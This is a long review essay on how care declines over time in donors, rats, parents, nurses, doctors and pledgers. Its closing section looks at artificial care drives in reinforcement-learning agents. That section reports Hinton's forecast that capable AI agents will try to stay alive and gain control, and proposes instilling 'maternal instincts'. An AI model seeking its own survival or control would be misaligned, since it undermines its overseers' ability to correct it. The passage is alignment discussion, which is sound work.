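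The experiment on Somalia offers better evidence that low concern can come from a lack of attention. Before the video, participants on average rated their knowledge of the situation at 1.4 out of 5 and its importance at 2.8. People who know so little about a crisis are unlikely to have grown used to it. After less than six minutes of video, the average ratings rose to 2.3 and 3.9, and about two-thirds of participants gave away some of their bonus. Some may have raised their ratings because they guessed what the researchers wanted, but the gifts cost them real money.

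### Number and repetition in the same experiment

In an experiment with 24 appeals by Västfjäll and colleagues, students gave less to larger groups, and they also gave less and showed weaker feelings later in the session. They had not run out of money, because they knew the researchers would collect only one of their gifts, chosen at random. The decline over the session could be habituation or boredom. It did not systematically change the effect of number, so students seem to have favored the single child throughout.

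In the team's experiments with Rokia and Moussa, each student saw only one appeal. Those who read about two children still offered less than those who read about one, so habituation can't explain that gap.

The two declines should therefore respond differently to rest. If a donor has grown tired of appeals, a month without them should restore much of her response to the next hungry child. But if she also gives less to eight children than to one, the break should not change that gap. Showing her what her gift will do for the children it reaches would be a better remedy.

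## Parental care: a drive that contact can strengthen

Parental care is the clearest biological example of a care drive. A newborn baby needs food, cleaning and comfort many times a day, so its parents cannot take a month off, as a donor tired of appeals can. Most parents go on providing this care. If repetition always weakened such a drive, parents would lose interest just when their young needed them most. In rats, repeated contact with pups can even start the drive in animals that at first avoid them.

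### A week with other rats' pups

Adult rats that have never had a litter tend to keep away from pups. In 1967 the psychologist Jay Rosenblatt showed that they start caring for pups if they live with them for long enough. In these experiments, researchers keep a virgin female with foster pups day and night and supply new pups every day until she looks after them. According to *Activation of the tail of the ventral tegmental area*, this usually takes six to eight days, although some rats need only two and others eleven. The virgin has no milk, but otherwise she treats the pups much as a mother would. She licks the pups, carries strays back to the nest and crouches over the litter in a nursing posture.

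A rat that has just given birth does all this immediately. Moltz, Lubin and colleagues (1970), in *Hormonal induction of maternal behavior in the ovariectomized nulliparous rat*, attributed this difference between new mothers and virgins to a combination of hormones, including estrogen, that act near the end of pregnancy. But virgins become maternal even after researchers have removed their ovaries, so the drive can start without the hormones of pregnancy. Li (2024), in *Roadmap for maternal behavior research in domestic dogs*, reports that adult males can also become parental after about seven days, while 20-day-old females take only one day, and concludes that every rat has the basic neural systems for parental care.

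Researchers call this change pup sensitization, and it does not always happen. The virgins in the experiment on the ventral tegmental area lived with newborn pups and still did not care for them eight or nine days later. Earlier researchers replaced the pups every day, so virgins may need pups that stay very young. Mice sensitize faster. By the third test in *Wired for motherhood*, virgin mice that spent two hours a day with pups retrieved them as fast as mothers did.

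### When habituation leads to more care

Li explains the change with the approach–withdrawal model. Pups arouse urges both to approach and to keep away, and the rat acts on the stronger one. In a virgin rat, the urge to keep away is stronger at first, largely because adult rats are wary of anything new. This wariness fades through ordinary habituation as the pups become familiar.

Suppose a virgin's urge to approach pups stays at 4, while her urge to avoid them starts at 7 and falls by 10% each day. Her avoidance is 4.1 on the sixth day and 3.7 on the seventh, so she starts to look after them on the seventh day, even though her wish to care for them has not grown.

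So habituation can increase care when it reduces fear. On his first day, a hospital volunteer might be too alarmed by a patient's wound to go near her. By his second week, he might feel less personal distress and sit beside her for an hour.

Loss of fear is probably not the whole explanation, because contact also makes pups attractive. In *Behavioral and neuroanatomical substrates contributing to motivation in the postpartum female rat*, Seip let virgin rats spend time with pups in one chamber and later tested which chamber they preferred. Even after brief contact, they strongly preferred the chamber where they had met the pups, as much as new mothers did. A rat that merely tolerated pups would have no reason to go back. However, *Exposure to pups influences the strength of maternal motivation* (Seip and Morrell, 2008) cites earlier reports that sensitized virgins are less eager than new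 mothers to seek out pups, so virgins may match mothers only on some tests.

### Hormones start the drive and contact maintains it

The medial preoptic area, a small region near the base of the brain, is the hub of the brain circuit for parental care. Damage to it stops rodents from retrieving pups, building nests and nursing, according to Day and Shea's *Dopamine dynamics underlying maternal motivation and reward*. The region acts on midbrain cells that release dopamine, a chemical involved in motivation and reward, into an area that also responds to sugar and cocaine. When researchers shut down these dopamine cells, mothers stopped retrieving pups but in some experiments still nursed them. So dopamine may matter more for retrieving pups than for looking after those already in the nest.

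Oxytocin, a hormone that also carries signals within the brain, makes the dopamine cells more active. The title of *Oxytocin receptors in the nucleus accumbens shell are necessary for the onset* indicates that maternal behavior in mice does not begin normally unless cells in part of the reward system can detect oxytocin. A competing network, which includes brain areas that process smell, drives avoidance. Li reports that disrupting this network makes virgin females and males more parental.

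Pregnancy and birth prepare the circuit, but the mother's care soon depends less on her hormones. *Hormonal and structural transformations in the caregiver's brain* describes experiments in which researchers removed the ovaries of mother rats. Mothers that had the operation within a day of giving birth licked and groomed their pups much less. When the researchers waited two or three days, the operation no longer abolished maternal behavior.

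The drive to care for pups also drifts with exposure, but contact seems to strengthen it. Li writes that a new mother needs only a few hours with her pups to stay highly responsive. If researchers then take the litter away and test her 25 days later, she is still more responsive than a mother who never had that contact. Virgins that have cared for pups also stay more responsive. This lasting effect does not form if researchers block the production of new proteins in the brain, which suggests that contact physically changes the circuit.

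### A decline that follows the pups' growth

A mother rat normally nurses for about three weeks, but her interest in her pups falls before then. In 2001, Mattson and colleagues measured this decline by letting mothers choose between a place they associated with their pups and one they associated with cocaine. Pereira and Morrell (2020) describe a later version of the test in *Infralimbic Cortex Biases Preference Decision Making for Offspring over Competing Cocaine-Associated Stimuli*. The apparatus has two side chambers with different wallpaper and flooring. On each of four consecutive days, the mother spends an hour in one chamber with her litter and half an hour in the other after an injection of cocaine. The next day, she can move freely through the apparatus for an hour, with neither pups nor cocaine present.

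*Characterization of maternal motivation in the lactating rat* (Wansaw, Pereira and Morrell, 2008) reports that Mattson and colleagues found more mothers preferred the pup chamber eight days after birth, while most preferred the cocaine chamber at sixteen days. The change between the two dates is more informative than the result on either date, which depends on the cocaine dose and so doesn't show that mothers prefer pups to cocaine in general. Pereira and Morrell chose a small dose so that similar numbers of mothers would prefer each chamber.

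The mothers' preference probably changed because the pups became somewhat less attractive, not because cocaine became more so. When Seip let mothers choose between cocaine and salt water at different times after birth, their preference for the cocaine chamber stayed about the same.

Li describes mother rats that, by late lactation, kick their pups, pin them to the floor, toss them aside or climb on top of the feeder to escape them. In his account, the urge to avoid the pups has again overtaken the urge to approach them.

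### Has the mother got used to her pups?

Habituation could produce some of this decline, since a mother has had far more contact with pups at sixteen days than at eight. But older pups also have fur, can move about, call less and need less help. If their need halves, the mother's urge to help also halves without any drift in her gain. To separate the two causes, researchers can give an experienced mother younger pups. If she has habituated to pups, she should respond weakly to the new litter too, because habituation carries over to similar stimuli.

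In *Prolongation of Lactation in the Rat by Litter Replacement*, Nicoll and Meites replaced the litters of 16 rats every ten days with four-day-old foster pups. At first each litter of six gained 9.6 grams a day. The gain fell to 6.3 grams by the third ten-day period, then held steady until the experiment ended on day 70. The researchers killed some rats at each stage to examine their glands, so only four remained at the end. *General discussion* describes a similar experiment in which the biologist H. M. Bruce kept three rats in milk for nine, ten and twelve months. They stopped producing milk only after she deliberately changed the conditions. Litter growth measures milk supply, not motivation, but pups can feed only if the mother lets them.

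A mother's response to a threat also depends partly on the age of the pups. In *Freezing suppression by oxytocin in central amygdala allows alternate defensive behaviours*, 12 mothers about three weeks after birth behaved more like new mothers when the pups were only four to six days old, paying more attention to the threat and spending less time with the pups. But ten mothers in their first week after birth reacted strongly to the threat even when the researchers gave them three-week-old pups, so the time since the mother gave birth also matters.

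*Interaction between Postpartum Stage and Litter Age on Maternal Caregiving* (2018) also found that a mother's postpartum stage affects her caregiving. The researchers gave newborn or eight-day-old litters to mothers that had given birth one or eight days earlier, and observed them five days later. Earlier-stage mothers spent more time with the younger litters than later-stage mothers did. However, older litters grew heavier with later-stage mothers, who may therefore be better suited to older pups and not simply worse at caring.

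The effect of the mother's stage could come from a change in her hormones or from her extra week of contact with pups. Researchers could separate these by taking the litter away for a few days and then giving her newborn pups. Her care should recover during the break if she had habituated to pups, but not if her hormones follow an internal schedule, unless the break resets that schedule.

### Parents who burn out

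Researchers can't replace a human baby every ten days, so it is harder to tell why a human parent's response changes. A father may react less to crying at six months because he has got used to it, because he can now tell hunger from boredom, or because he hasn't slept. Researchers could keep the cries constant by playing parents the same recordings of unfamiliar babies every few months.

Isabelle Roskam, Moïra Mikolajczak and other psychologists have studied parents whose care breaks down under prolonged stress. *A Theoretical and Clinical Framework for Parental Burnout* describes overwhelming exhaustion in the parental role, followed by emotional distance from the children. An exhausted mother may still make dinner and drive her son to school, but do little else with him. So feeling and closeness can fall while practical help continues. *Validation of the Ukrainian version of the Parental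 Burnout Assessment* explains that the current questionnaire also asks parents whether they are fed up with the role and whether they have changed from the parent they used to be.

Roskam and colleagues surveyed 17,409 parents in 42 countries in the largest study of parental burnout so far. *How is parenting stress related to parental burnout among children’s mothers* gives the study's rates as about 5% in Western countries and 1–2% in Asian ones, while *Parental Burnout* reports 8.9% for the United States. As with compassion fatigue, the rate depends heavily on the cutoff. In *Validity of the Parental Burnout Inventory Among Dutch Employees*, 0.2% of parents were burnt out when the cutoff was having symptoms at least weekly, but 7.7% were when it was scoring far above the group's average.

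Parental burnout can harm children. *Parental burnout and borderline personality stand out to predict child maltreatment* found that burnout and borderline personality, a disorder that involves unstable emotions and relationships, were the best predictors of both neglect and violence, even after adjusting for parents' wish to look good. Burnout still predicted both after adjusting for borderline personality. Neglect may in turn worsen burnout, a cycle that *Parental burnout and resilience intervention among Chinese parents during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes.

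Roskam and Mikolajczak attribute burnout to a lasting imbalance between the demands of parenting and the resources to meet them. *Exhausted Parents* reviews research in which mothers had higher burnout scores if their children had diabetes or bowel disease, or had survived a brain tumor. The difference for fathers could have been due to chance. Neglecting one's own needs may also contribute to burnout. *A systematic review of parental burnout and related factors among parents* includes a survey of 215 mothers of infants. Those who cared for others at their own expense were more burnt out, partly because they were less kind to themselves.

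*No evidence of a decrease in parental burnout following a child’s entry* found no sign, across four surveys of parents, that burnout fell after their child started childcare. If caring for a child simply used up a parent's energy, the hours off should have helped. But parents may have filled those hours with paid work, or the new routine may have brought demands of its own.

### What keeps the drive going

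Reward from the young has the best experimental support. Seip temporarily switched off the brain region containing the dopamine cells in mother rats, and they stopped preferring the chamber associated with pups until the region recovered. Virgin rats still preferred cocaine when the region was switched off, so they could still want something and remember where they had found it. The experiment shows that a mother rat's attraction to pups depends on the region, but it doesn't show that human parents burn out because children stop being rewarding.

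Being able to act may also help sustain care. Day and Shea describe a 1973 experiment in which Van Hemel trained virgin mice to press levers for pups. One lever gave access to pups behind a barrier, and the other to pups that the mice could carry to a nest. The mice consistently preferred the pups they could carry. This fits the idea that responses fade faster in people who can only listen to suffering, like those in the trial by Ashar and colleagues. But the barrier limited contact, and the mice may have enjoyed carrying pups whether or not it helped the pups. To test whether visible success sustains care, researchers would have to vary whether the pups became warmer or calmer after the mice moved them.

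These experiments barely test attachment to a particular child, which seems the most obvious reason human parents keep caring. Rats readily care for foster pups, and Bruce's rats went on producing milk for one foster litter after another, so nursing can last without attachment to particular pups. Mice discriminate more. In *Foster Dams Rear Fighters*, ten mothers with foster pups took longer to retrieve the first one, and licked the pups less, than nine mothers with their own. The comparison doesn't show whether care for one's own young also lasts longer. In people, attachment evidently doesn't guarantee lasting care, because burnt-out parents withdraw from their own children.

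## Rules, routines and commitments: do they last better than feelings?

Burnt-out parents may keep cooking dinner and driving their children to school after they stop feeling close to them, perhaps out of duty or routine. If so, care might last longer when it rests on a principle, such as that one should help people in need, than when it depends on the carer's feelings.

### Bloom's case against empathy

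The Yale psychologist Paul Bloom, in *Against Empathy* (2016), argues that affective empathy, or feeling other people's pain, is a poor guide to helping them. He favors compassion, or empathic concern. Yale Alumni Magazine's *The dark side of empathy* quotes him describing compassion as "a more distanced love and kindness and concern for others".

Bloom thinks affective empathy is biased and can drive people to take excessive revenge on those who cause harm. *Empathy anger and richness of life* (2017) describes his case against it as mainly practical and less absolute than his slogans suggest. In a radio interview quoted in Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Against Empathy*, he called empathy "fatiguing" and said that the best doctors, therapists and philanthropists don't feel the suffering of others.

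Of the complaints about empathy, only the one about fatigue concerns decline over time. Bloom's remedy, compassion, doesn't fully answer it because compassion is also a feeling. Klimecki and Singer expect compassion to last better than shared pain, but their training experiments did not measure exhaustion. Care that doesn't depend on feeling at all has to rely on a rule, which goes further than Bloom's proposal.

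Critics reply that a rule can't supply the motive for following it. In the philosophy thesis *Against Bloom*, Masterson (2020) disputes that people would, or even could, be better off without empathy. *Helping but Not Always Empathic* (Bekkers and Wilhelm, 2006) describes the theory of the psychologist Martin Hoffman, who argued that empathy gives moral principles an "affective charge", while principles keep empathy from becoming too strong or too weak. On this view, a nurse who had lost all feeling for her patients would still know that she should sit with a dying man, but she would feel little motivation to do it.

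Both sides may be partly right. Suppose a rule adds 2 to the invented nurse's urge to help, whatever her gain. If the need is 6 and exposure has lowered her gain to 0.6, feeling alone gives an urge of 3.6, which is too weak for a burden of 4. The rule raises the urge to 5.6, so she helps. On a bad night the burden rises to 7, and she stops helping even with the rule. At her original gain of 1, feeling and rule together would have given an urge of 8, enough even for that night.

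### Do people help on principle?

In a 2006 paper, an early version of work they published in 2010, Bekkers and Wilhelm looked for helping based on principle in the General Social Survey, a regular survey of American adults. In the 2002 survey, 1,372 people answered seven questions about empathic concern and three about the "principle of care", the belief that one should help those in need. They also said which of 13 kinds of help they had given in the past year, from letting a stranger ahead in line to donating blood.

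People with more concern tended to hold the principle more strongly (a correlation of 0.51), and people with more of either helped more. For example, 45% of participants had volunteered for a charity, and those who scored one standard deviation higher on the principle were 11 percentage points more likely to have done so. Among people with equally strong principles, those with more concern were reliably more helpful in only three of the 13 ways of helping (letting a stranger ahead, carrying a stranger's belongings and giving to a homeless person), while among people with equal concern, those with stronger principles were reliably more helpful in 12.

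Concern still mattered in three cases, and in all of them the helper meets the other person. Once the researchers allowed for the principle, concern made no detectable difference to giving to charity, volunteering or donating blood. These are the kinds of help one would hope a principle could support, since feeling is least reliable when the sufferers are distant and numerous.

But concern may work through principle rather than compete with it. Bekkers and Wilhelm estimate that principle accounts for about four-fifths of the link between concern and helping. Hoffman thinks a child's concern for particular people develops into a general belief about helping. If he is right, a nurse whose concern fades might keep the principle it gave her or slowly lose that too. Surveying people only once can't show which happens.

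Participants may also have made themselves sound kinder than they are. According to NORC, the organization that runs the survey, a solid majority gave the empathetic answer to every question about concern. Participants reported the first ten kinds of help just before they rated their principles, so someone who had mentioned her volunteering may have felt bound to agree that helping matters. They reported the last three kinds later, on a written form, and the principle was still associated with two of them. The survey measured the warm concern that Bloom approves of, so it doesn't test his complaint about shared pain.

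Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*, measured affective empathy in 119 effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their donations, 65 people who had given an organ to a stranger, and 176 people from the general population. The effective altruists reported giving away 15.6% of their income on average, the organ donors 10.5% and the general population 3.7%. Effective altruists tended to reason better, while organ donors tended to feel more empathy. But empathy and reasoning each predicted more impartial and effective helping, and people with both were often the most willing to help strangers.

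This counts against Bloom's view that shared feeling makes people partial. It is weak evidence about endurance, because the team tested everyone at a single point in time and would have missed people who had once been generous but stopped.

### Washing hands at the end of a shift

Hand-washing is a good test of whether rules last, because clean hands protect patients equally well whether or not the nurse feels anything for them. *The Impact of Time at Work and Time off From Work* (Dai, Milkman and colleagues, 2015) studied 4,157 caregivers, most of them nurses, in 35 American hospitals. For three years, radio sensors recorded whether staff cleaned their hands on entering and leaving a patient's room, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal.

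Across more than 13.7 million occasions for hand washing, compliance fell by an estimated 8.7 percentage points over a 12-hour shift. AHRQ PSNet's *The impact of time at work and time off from work* (2015) reports average compliance of about 43% in the first hour and 35% in the last. The fall was steeper on intense shifts and after a week of long hours. Staff who had a longer break between shifts washed their hands more often afterward, especially if their compliance had been low at the end of the previous shift.

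So rule-following wore down during the day and recovered with rest, much like the feelings of the tired residents in Jerusalem. That decline would not count as drift. Fatigue is also a small part of the problem, since staff missed about 65 of every 100 occasions in the last hour and would have missed 57 of those when fresh.

Some of the remaining failures come from workload. *The impact of workload on hand hygiene compliance* reports that compliance stayed at about 40% until there were 30 occasions for hand hygiene an hour, then fell by about 1% for each additional one. The rule competed with other work, as it does for the invented nurse on her bad night.

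Whether people follow a rule also depends on their motives. In *What are the predictors of hand hygiene compliance*, intensive care staff washed their hands on 61.7% of occasions when doing so protected themselves, but on only 42.5% when it protected the patient. The occasions differ in other ways, and some may be easier to forget. Still, the critics of pure principle seem to be right that a rule needs a motive, although here the motive is partly self-interest. *Hand hygiene after the COVID-19 pandemic* describes a hospital where compliance fell from 90.3% to 82.6% once the pandemic had passed. The researchers suspect that staff became less afraid of infection as news coverage declined, which would mean that fear had been keeping compliance up.

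### Warnings that nobody reads

Hospital software warns doctors when a prescription might harm a patient. Doctors dismiss most of these warnings, and people in the field blame alert fatigue, a declining response to repeated warnings. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* cites research in two large hospitals where doctors dismissed 83.3% of drug-allergy warnings in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013. The doctors may have stopped paying attention, or the software may have produced more warnings that deserved to be dismissed.

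In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to separate the effects of overload and desensitization on 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year about care such as vaccinations, and accepted about a fifth. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept each one. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. The number of patients they saw made no detectable difference.

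If clinicians were getting used to reminders, they should have responded most when a reminder was new and less as months passed. The team followed six new reminders and found no such decline. But they cite an earlier study in which the response to alerts about joining clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Habituation may therefore affect some warnings, but a doctor who declines a vaccine reminder in March for a good reason will probably decline it again in June even without habituation.

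The rate at which doctors dismiss warnings doesn't show whether they are using good judgment or not paying attention. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* mentions a hospital whose system produced 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant, so about four mattered. A doctor who dismissed 44 alerts at random would have the same dismissal rate as a careful doctor who dismissed only the 44 insignificant ones, but on average she would heed only one important warning in every three admissions. The hospital withdrew the system and designed one with 75% fewer alerts, which doctors accepted more readily.

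### How accepted damage grows

People can also keep to a rule while its meaning changes. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA came to launch the space shuttle that broke apart on January 28, 1986. The failure began at rubber seals called O-rings, which engineers had seen damaged on earlier flights. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the engineers added a heat-resistant putty, the shuttle kept returning, and NASA came to regard the damage as an acceptable risk.

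Vaughan calls this process the normalization of deviance. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her as saying that nobody was playing Russian roulette. Engineers and managers examined the damage, saw that later missions succeeded and gradually accepted more damage, in "an incremental descent into poor judgment".

A small allowance can grow quickly if people judge each case against the last one they accepted. Suppose a review board allows 10% more damage than the worst seal that has flown safely. After eight such decisions, the limit has more than doubled, although the board followed its procedure every time and no single step looked reckless.

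This resembles habituation, since people respond less to a sign of danger after it has repeatedly led to no harm. But the engineers noticed the damage and discussed it. Their beliefs about what it meant had changed, whether or not their alarm had faded. Vaughan's case also ended in disaster. Organizations often relax rules that really were too strict, and those cases get less attention.

### Promises to give

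Giving What We Can asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, usually a tenth, until they retire. A pledge made once might protect giving from later changes in mood. *GWWC Reporting Attrition Visualization* plots the share of each year's pledgers who still report their donations. Many stop reporting early on, then losses slow to about 2–6% a year. People who joined from about 2015 onward stopped reporting faster than earlier members.

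If 60 of 100 pledgers were still reporting after the early losses, a 2% annual loss would leave 49 after ten more years, while a 6% annual loss would leave 32.

The number of members who stopped giving is harder to estimate. Members don't have to report anything, so someone who gives every month but ignores the annual survey looks the same as someone who has quit. An older figure of 65–70% retention within two years mostly measured the share of members who had answered a survey. Members can also give less in one year and make up for it later. But nobody checks reported donations, so some members who seem to have kept the pledge may not have.

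Whether the pledge is fading also depends on whether one counts money or people. If 100 people each give $5,000 and ten years later 60 of them each give $9,000, the total has risen from $500,000 to $540,000 although 40 people have stopped. Evaluators have found a similar pattern, with rising gifts from the remaining members making up for those who left. Charities lose nothing in that case, but the 40 people who stopped matter more than the total as evidence about whether promises last. They may have lost interest, or they may have lost their jobs. People with high incomes kept the pledge far more often than people with low incomes, so the financial burden probably explains some of the dropout.

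### What an outsider would notice

A supervisor who checks only whether the hypothetical nurse helps can miss a fall in her feeling for a long time, because she keeps helping until her urge to help is weaker than the burden of helping. Skipped rules are easier to catch because each missed wash leaves a gap in the record.

| Failure | A check that could find it | A check that could miss it |
|---|---|---|
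| Feeling weakens | Testing the same person's response to the same cases every year | Counting how often she helps |
| Someone skips a rule | Automatic records | Visits that staff know about |
| People reinterpret a rule | An outsider comparing practice with the original standard | An audit against the current standard |
| Someone follows a rule without attention | Reviewing which warnings a doctor dismissed | Counting how many she answered |
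| A pledge lapses | Donation receipts | A voluntary survey |

Staff tend to behave better when they know someone is watching. *High Bed Occupancy Rates in Internal Medicine Departments* reports that trained observers recorded hand-washing on 78.3% of occasions, far more than sensors recorded in the hospitals that Dai and colleagues studied. The hospitals differ, so observation may account for only part of the gap.

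Checks also lose their effect. *Effectiveness over time of a multimodal intervention to improve compliance* reports that a hygiene campaign in an intensive care unit raised compliance, which then mostly began to fall between the fourth and sixth quarters. The researchers recommend repeating such a campaign within a year. In *Internet of things in healthcare for patient safety*, nurses received daily feedback from sensors, and compliance rose until the middle of 2015. The feedback then stopped, and recorded compliance fell in 2016. Some sensors had also broken, so the nurses may have washed their hands more often than the records show.

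## An artificial care drive: which kinds of decay would it inherit?

Hospitals can't change what their nurses find rewarding, so they rely on rules, reminders and sensors. The designer of an artificial agent has more control over what it finds rewarding, and several researchers have proposed building in a care drive. Some of the mechanisms that weaken care in people would appear in such an agent only if the designer included them, but others could arise from almost any drive that makes another's suffering unpleasant to the agent.

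### How an artificial agent learns what to do

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The designer writes a reward function, which scores what happens at each step. The agent uses these scores to update its learned values, which are estimates of how much reward a situation or an action will bring. It mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. For example, a hospital robot might earn 10 points when a patient's pain goes away and lose 2 for the effort of fetching the drug. After a few successes, its estimate for fetching is close to 8, so it fetches drugs regularly.

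Care in this robot could weaken in two places. The reward function could start to give fewer points for the same relief, which would be a fall in gain. Or the reward function could stay the same while the learned values changed, because the robot had found something that gave it more points or because its first estimate was too high.

### Mothers, machines and sympathy

In August 2025 the computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Las Vegas that AI systems need "maternal instincts". In *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, Rogelberg (2025) reports that Hinton expects any capable AI agent to try to stay alive and gain more control, so he doubts that people can keep such systems in check by dominating them. The only case he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby and its mother. He also thinks most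 caring AI systems would not want to remove the instinct, because they would not want people to die.

That last argument covers deliberate removal, but care can also fade without anyone deciding that it should. Parents who burn out don't choose to feel distant from their children. Mother rats also lose interest in their pups as the pups grow up, so the instinct Hinton wants to copy naturally fades.

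According to an opinion piece on TechCentral.ie, the philosopher Paul Thagard objects to the maternal comparison because human maternal instincts are bound up with chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms. The piece adds that people use the image of a mother because they have no satisfying engineering answer to the problem of control. Thagard's point is a good reason not to expect a machine to have maternal feelings just because its makers call it a mother, but it doesn't rule out a reward function that does part of the same job without hormones.

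Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at Astera, has tried to describe what that reward function might contain. *Social drives 1* (2025) treats the brain as a reinforcement learner with dozens of innate drives, which make pain bad and eating when hungry good. One group of rewards, which he calls Sympathy Reward, makes it pleasant to think of a friend being happy and unpleasant to think of a friend suffering. Another, Approval Reward, makes people want those they like and admire to think well of them. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he considers giving versions of both to a hypothetical AI that learns as he thinks the brain does, and leaving out the drives that make people enjoy an enemy's pain or pick fights. He reports no experiments with such an agent and writes that his ideas need much more scrutiny.

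### Food for a partner

Yoshida and Man (2024) simulated much simpler agents in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*. They based the simulation on experiments in which capuchin monkeys on either side of a mesh shared food that only one of them could reach. In the simulation, one agent has the food and the other can do nothing. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low at each step. The agent with the food can eat it to make its own energy high or pass it to make its partner's energy high. The episode ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

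The reward comes from a quantity called the drive, written *D*, which measures how far an agent's state is from the ideal. At each step the reward is

reward = β × (*D* before − *D* after),

where β is a fixed scaling constant. Anything that brings the agent closer to the ideal earns points, and anything that moves it away loses them. With the researchers' figures, *D* is about 0.05 when energy is high and 3.0 when it is low. To make one agent care about the other, they changed the drive to

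*D* = *D* of self + 0.5 × *D* of partner.

This is homeostatic coupling, in which one agent's internal well-being depends directly on another's.

A single step shows what the coupling does. Suppose that the agent with the food has high energy, its partner has low energy, and β is 1. If the agent passes the food, its partner's drive falls by 2.94 and the agent receives half of that, 1.47, as reward. Passing also carries a 10% risk that the agent's own energy drops, which would reduce its reward by 2.94, or 0.29 on average. The expected reward is therefore about 1.18 for passing and zero for eating. Without the coupling, passing would lose 0.29 on average, so the agent would do better to keep eating, even when it isn't hungry.

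Yoshida and Man compared four kinds of agent over 20 runs each. One looked after only its own energy, one could also observe its partner's energy but had no coupling, one had coupling but could not observe its partner, and one had both. Only the two kinds with coupling kept both agents going for long. The coupled agent that could not observe its partner passed food very often, apparently as a precaution, while the one that could observe its partner passed food mainly when the partner needed it.

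The same pattern appeared in two larger worlds, where only the coupled agents learned to bring food to a stranded partner. In one, an agent had to carry food along a corridor of five positions to a trapped partner. In the other, both agents moved around a field, and either could have an accident or run so low on energy that it could not move until the other fed it.

Real agents can't read each other's energy levels directly. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) therefore gave each agent an "expression", five numbers that depend on its energy. The agent learned to work out its own energy from its own expression, then applied the same method to its partner's expression. The table gives the average number of steps that both agents survived in the corridor, with and without training to read expressions.

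| What the agent had | Trained to read expressions | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Sight of the partner's expression only | 356 | 368 |
| Coupling only | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Both | 2,625 | 1,125 |

Energy in this world falls by 0.003 per time step, and an episode ends when energy reaches −1. An agent that starts at 0 and never eats lasts about 333 time steps, so the episodes without coupling ended at about the time an unfed partner would starve. Seeing an expression of need did not lead these agents to help. Of the four steps from need to help, they could notice the need, but they had no gain to turn it into a response.

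The results for the untrained agents are harder to explain. These agents read the partner's expression using random settings, but when coupled, they still kept the partner alive much longer than an uncoupled agent did. Yoshida and Man had not expected this and call for more experiments. The results for the untrained coupled agents varied widely, with a margin of about 800 steps either way.

These agents are small programs in simple worlds, and the results give no evidence that they feel anything. The coupling also resembles personal distress more than concern, because an agent helps others in order to improve its own score.

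### Habituation needs something that lowers the gain

In Yoshida and Man's formula, the hundredth hungry partner counts as much as the first because the weight stays fixed at 0.5. In reinforcement learning, repetition shrinks a reward only if the reward function or one of its inputs allows for it. Yoshida and Man did not test whether helping drifts over a long run, and a fall in gain could not have caused such drift in their design.

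A designer could lower the gain by accident. Engineers often rescale rewards or inputs to keep their typical size steady, which makes learning more stable. This is harmless if everything shrinks by the same factor. If the reward for relief falls from 10 to 1 and the penalty for helping falls from 2 to 0.2, helping is still worth it. The learning method that Yoshida and Man used rescales its estimates of how much better than expected each action turned out, but it does this for all actions together and doesn't single out the partner.

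Rescaling only the signal of need would have a different effect. Suppose an agent divides each patient's pain score by the average score it has seen lately. On a ward where the average is 2, a score of 4 becomes 2. On a burns unit where the average is 8, the same score becomes 0.5 and affects the agent a quarter as much. This resembles the shift in the nurse's idea of severe pain, and it would reverse after some time on a milder ward.

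An artificial care drive that closely copied the human mechanism could also inherit habituation. In Byrnes's account, bodily arousal at the sight of another person reflects how important that person seems and multiplies the sympathy one feels. Arousal tends to fall as a stimulus becomes familiar. If the designer copied the multiplier along with the drive, the agent could grow less sympathetic toward people it saw every day. Byrnes doesn't draw this conclusion, and nobody has built the circuit to test it.

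An example with invented numbers shows how much recovery matters. Relieving a patient is worth 10 points at full gain, helping subtracts 2, and the gain falls by 10% with each exposure and never recovers.

| Exposure | Gain | Worth of relief | Cost of helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.00 | 10.0 | 2 |
| 8th | 0.48 | 4.8 | 2 |
| 16th | 0.21 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 17th | 0.19 | 1.9 | 2 |

Helping stops after the 16th exposure, when the gain has lost about four-fifths of its strength.

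With the overnight recovery from the earlier example, the nurse's gain never fell below 0.27. At that level relief is still worth 2.7 points, more than the 2 points that helping subtracts, so she never stops helping. If helping subtracted 4 points, she would eventually help only the first five of her eight patients each day.

An agent that acts on learned values would stop helping later than the table suggests. Suppose its estimate of the value of relief starts at 10 and moves a fifth of the way toward the latest reward each time. The estimate lags behind the falling reward, so the agent keeps helping until the 22nd exposure. The last six times it helps, the reward from relief is too small to justify the effort. This kind of habit could hide a fall in gain for a while, as a nurse's sense of duty can, but the agent would still eventually stop helping.

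### Tiredness and large numbers

An artificial agent doesn't get tired as a nurse does after a night shift, but Yoshida and Man deliberately gave their agents bodies that can run low on energy, and this alone can make them help less. In the corridor, an agent's drive is the square of its distance from the ideal energy of 0, plus half the square of its partner's, and a meal adds 0.1. If both are at −0.5, eating the food lowers the drive by 0.09, while passing it lowers the drive by only 0.045. If the partner stays at −0.5 and we ignore the walk, passing the food lowers the drive more than eating it only when the agent's own energy is above about −0.275.

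So an agent that is itself in need helps less, but this isn't drift, because the weight it gives its partner hasn't changed. The agent is like the nurse on an understaffed ward, and the effect ends when it has eaten. A designer can reduce the problem by giving the agent fewer needs of its own, but Yoshida and Man are interested in agents that care because they are themselves vulnerable.

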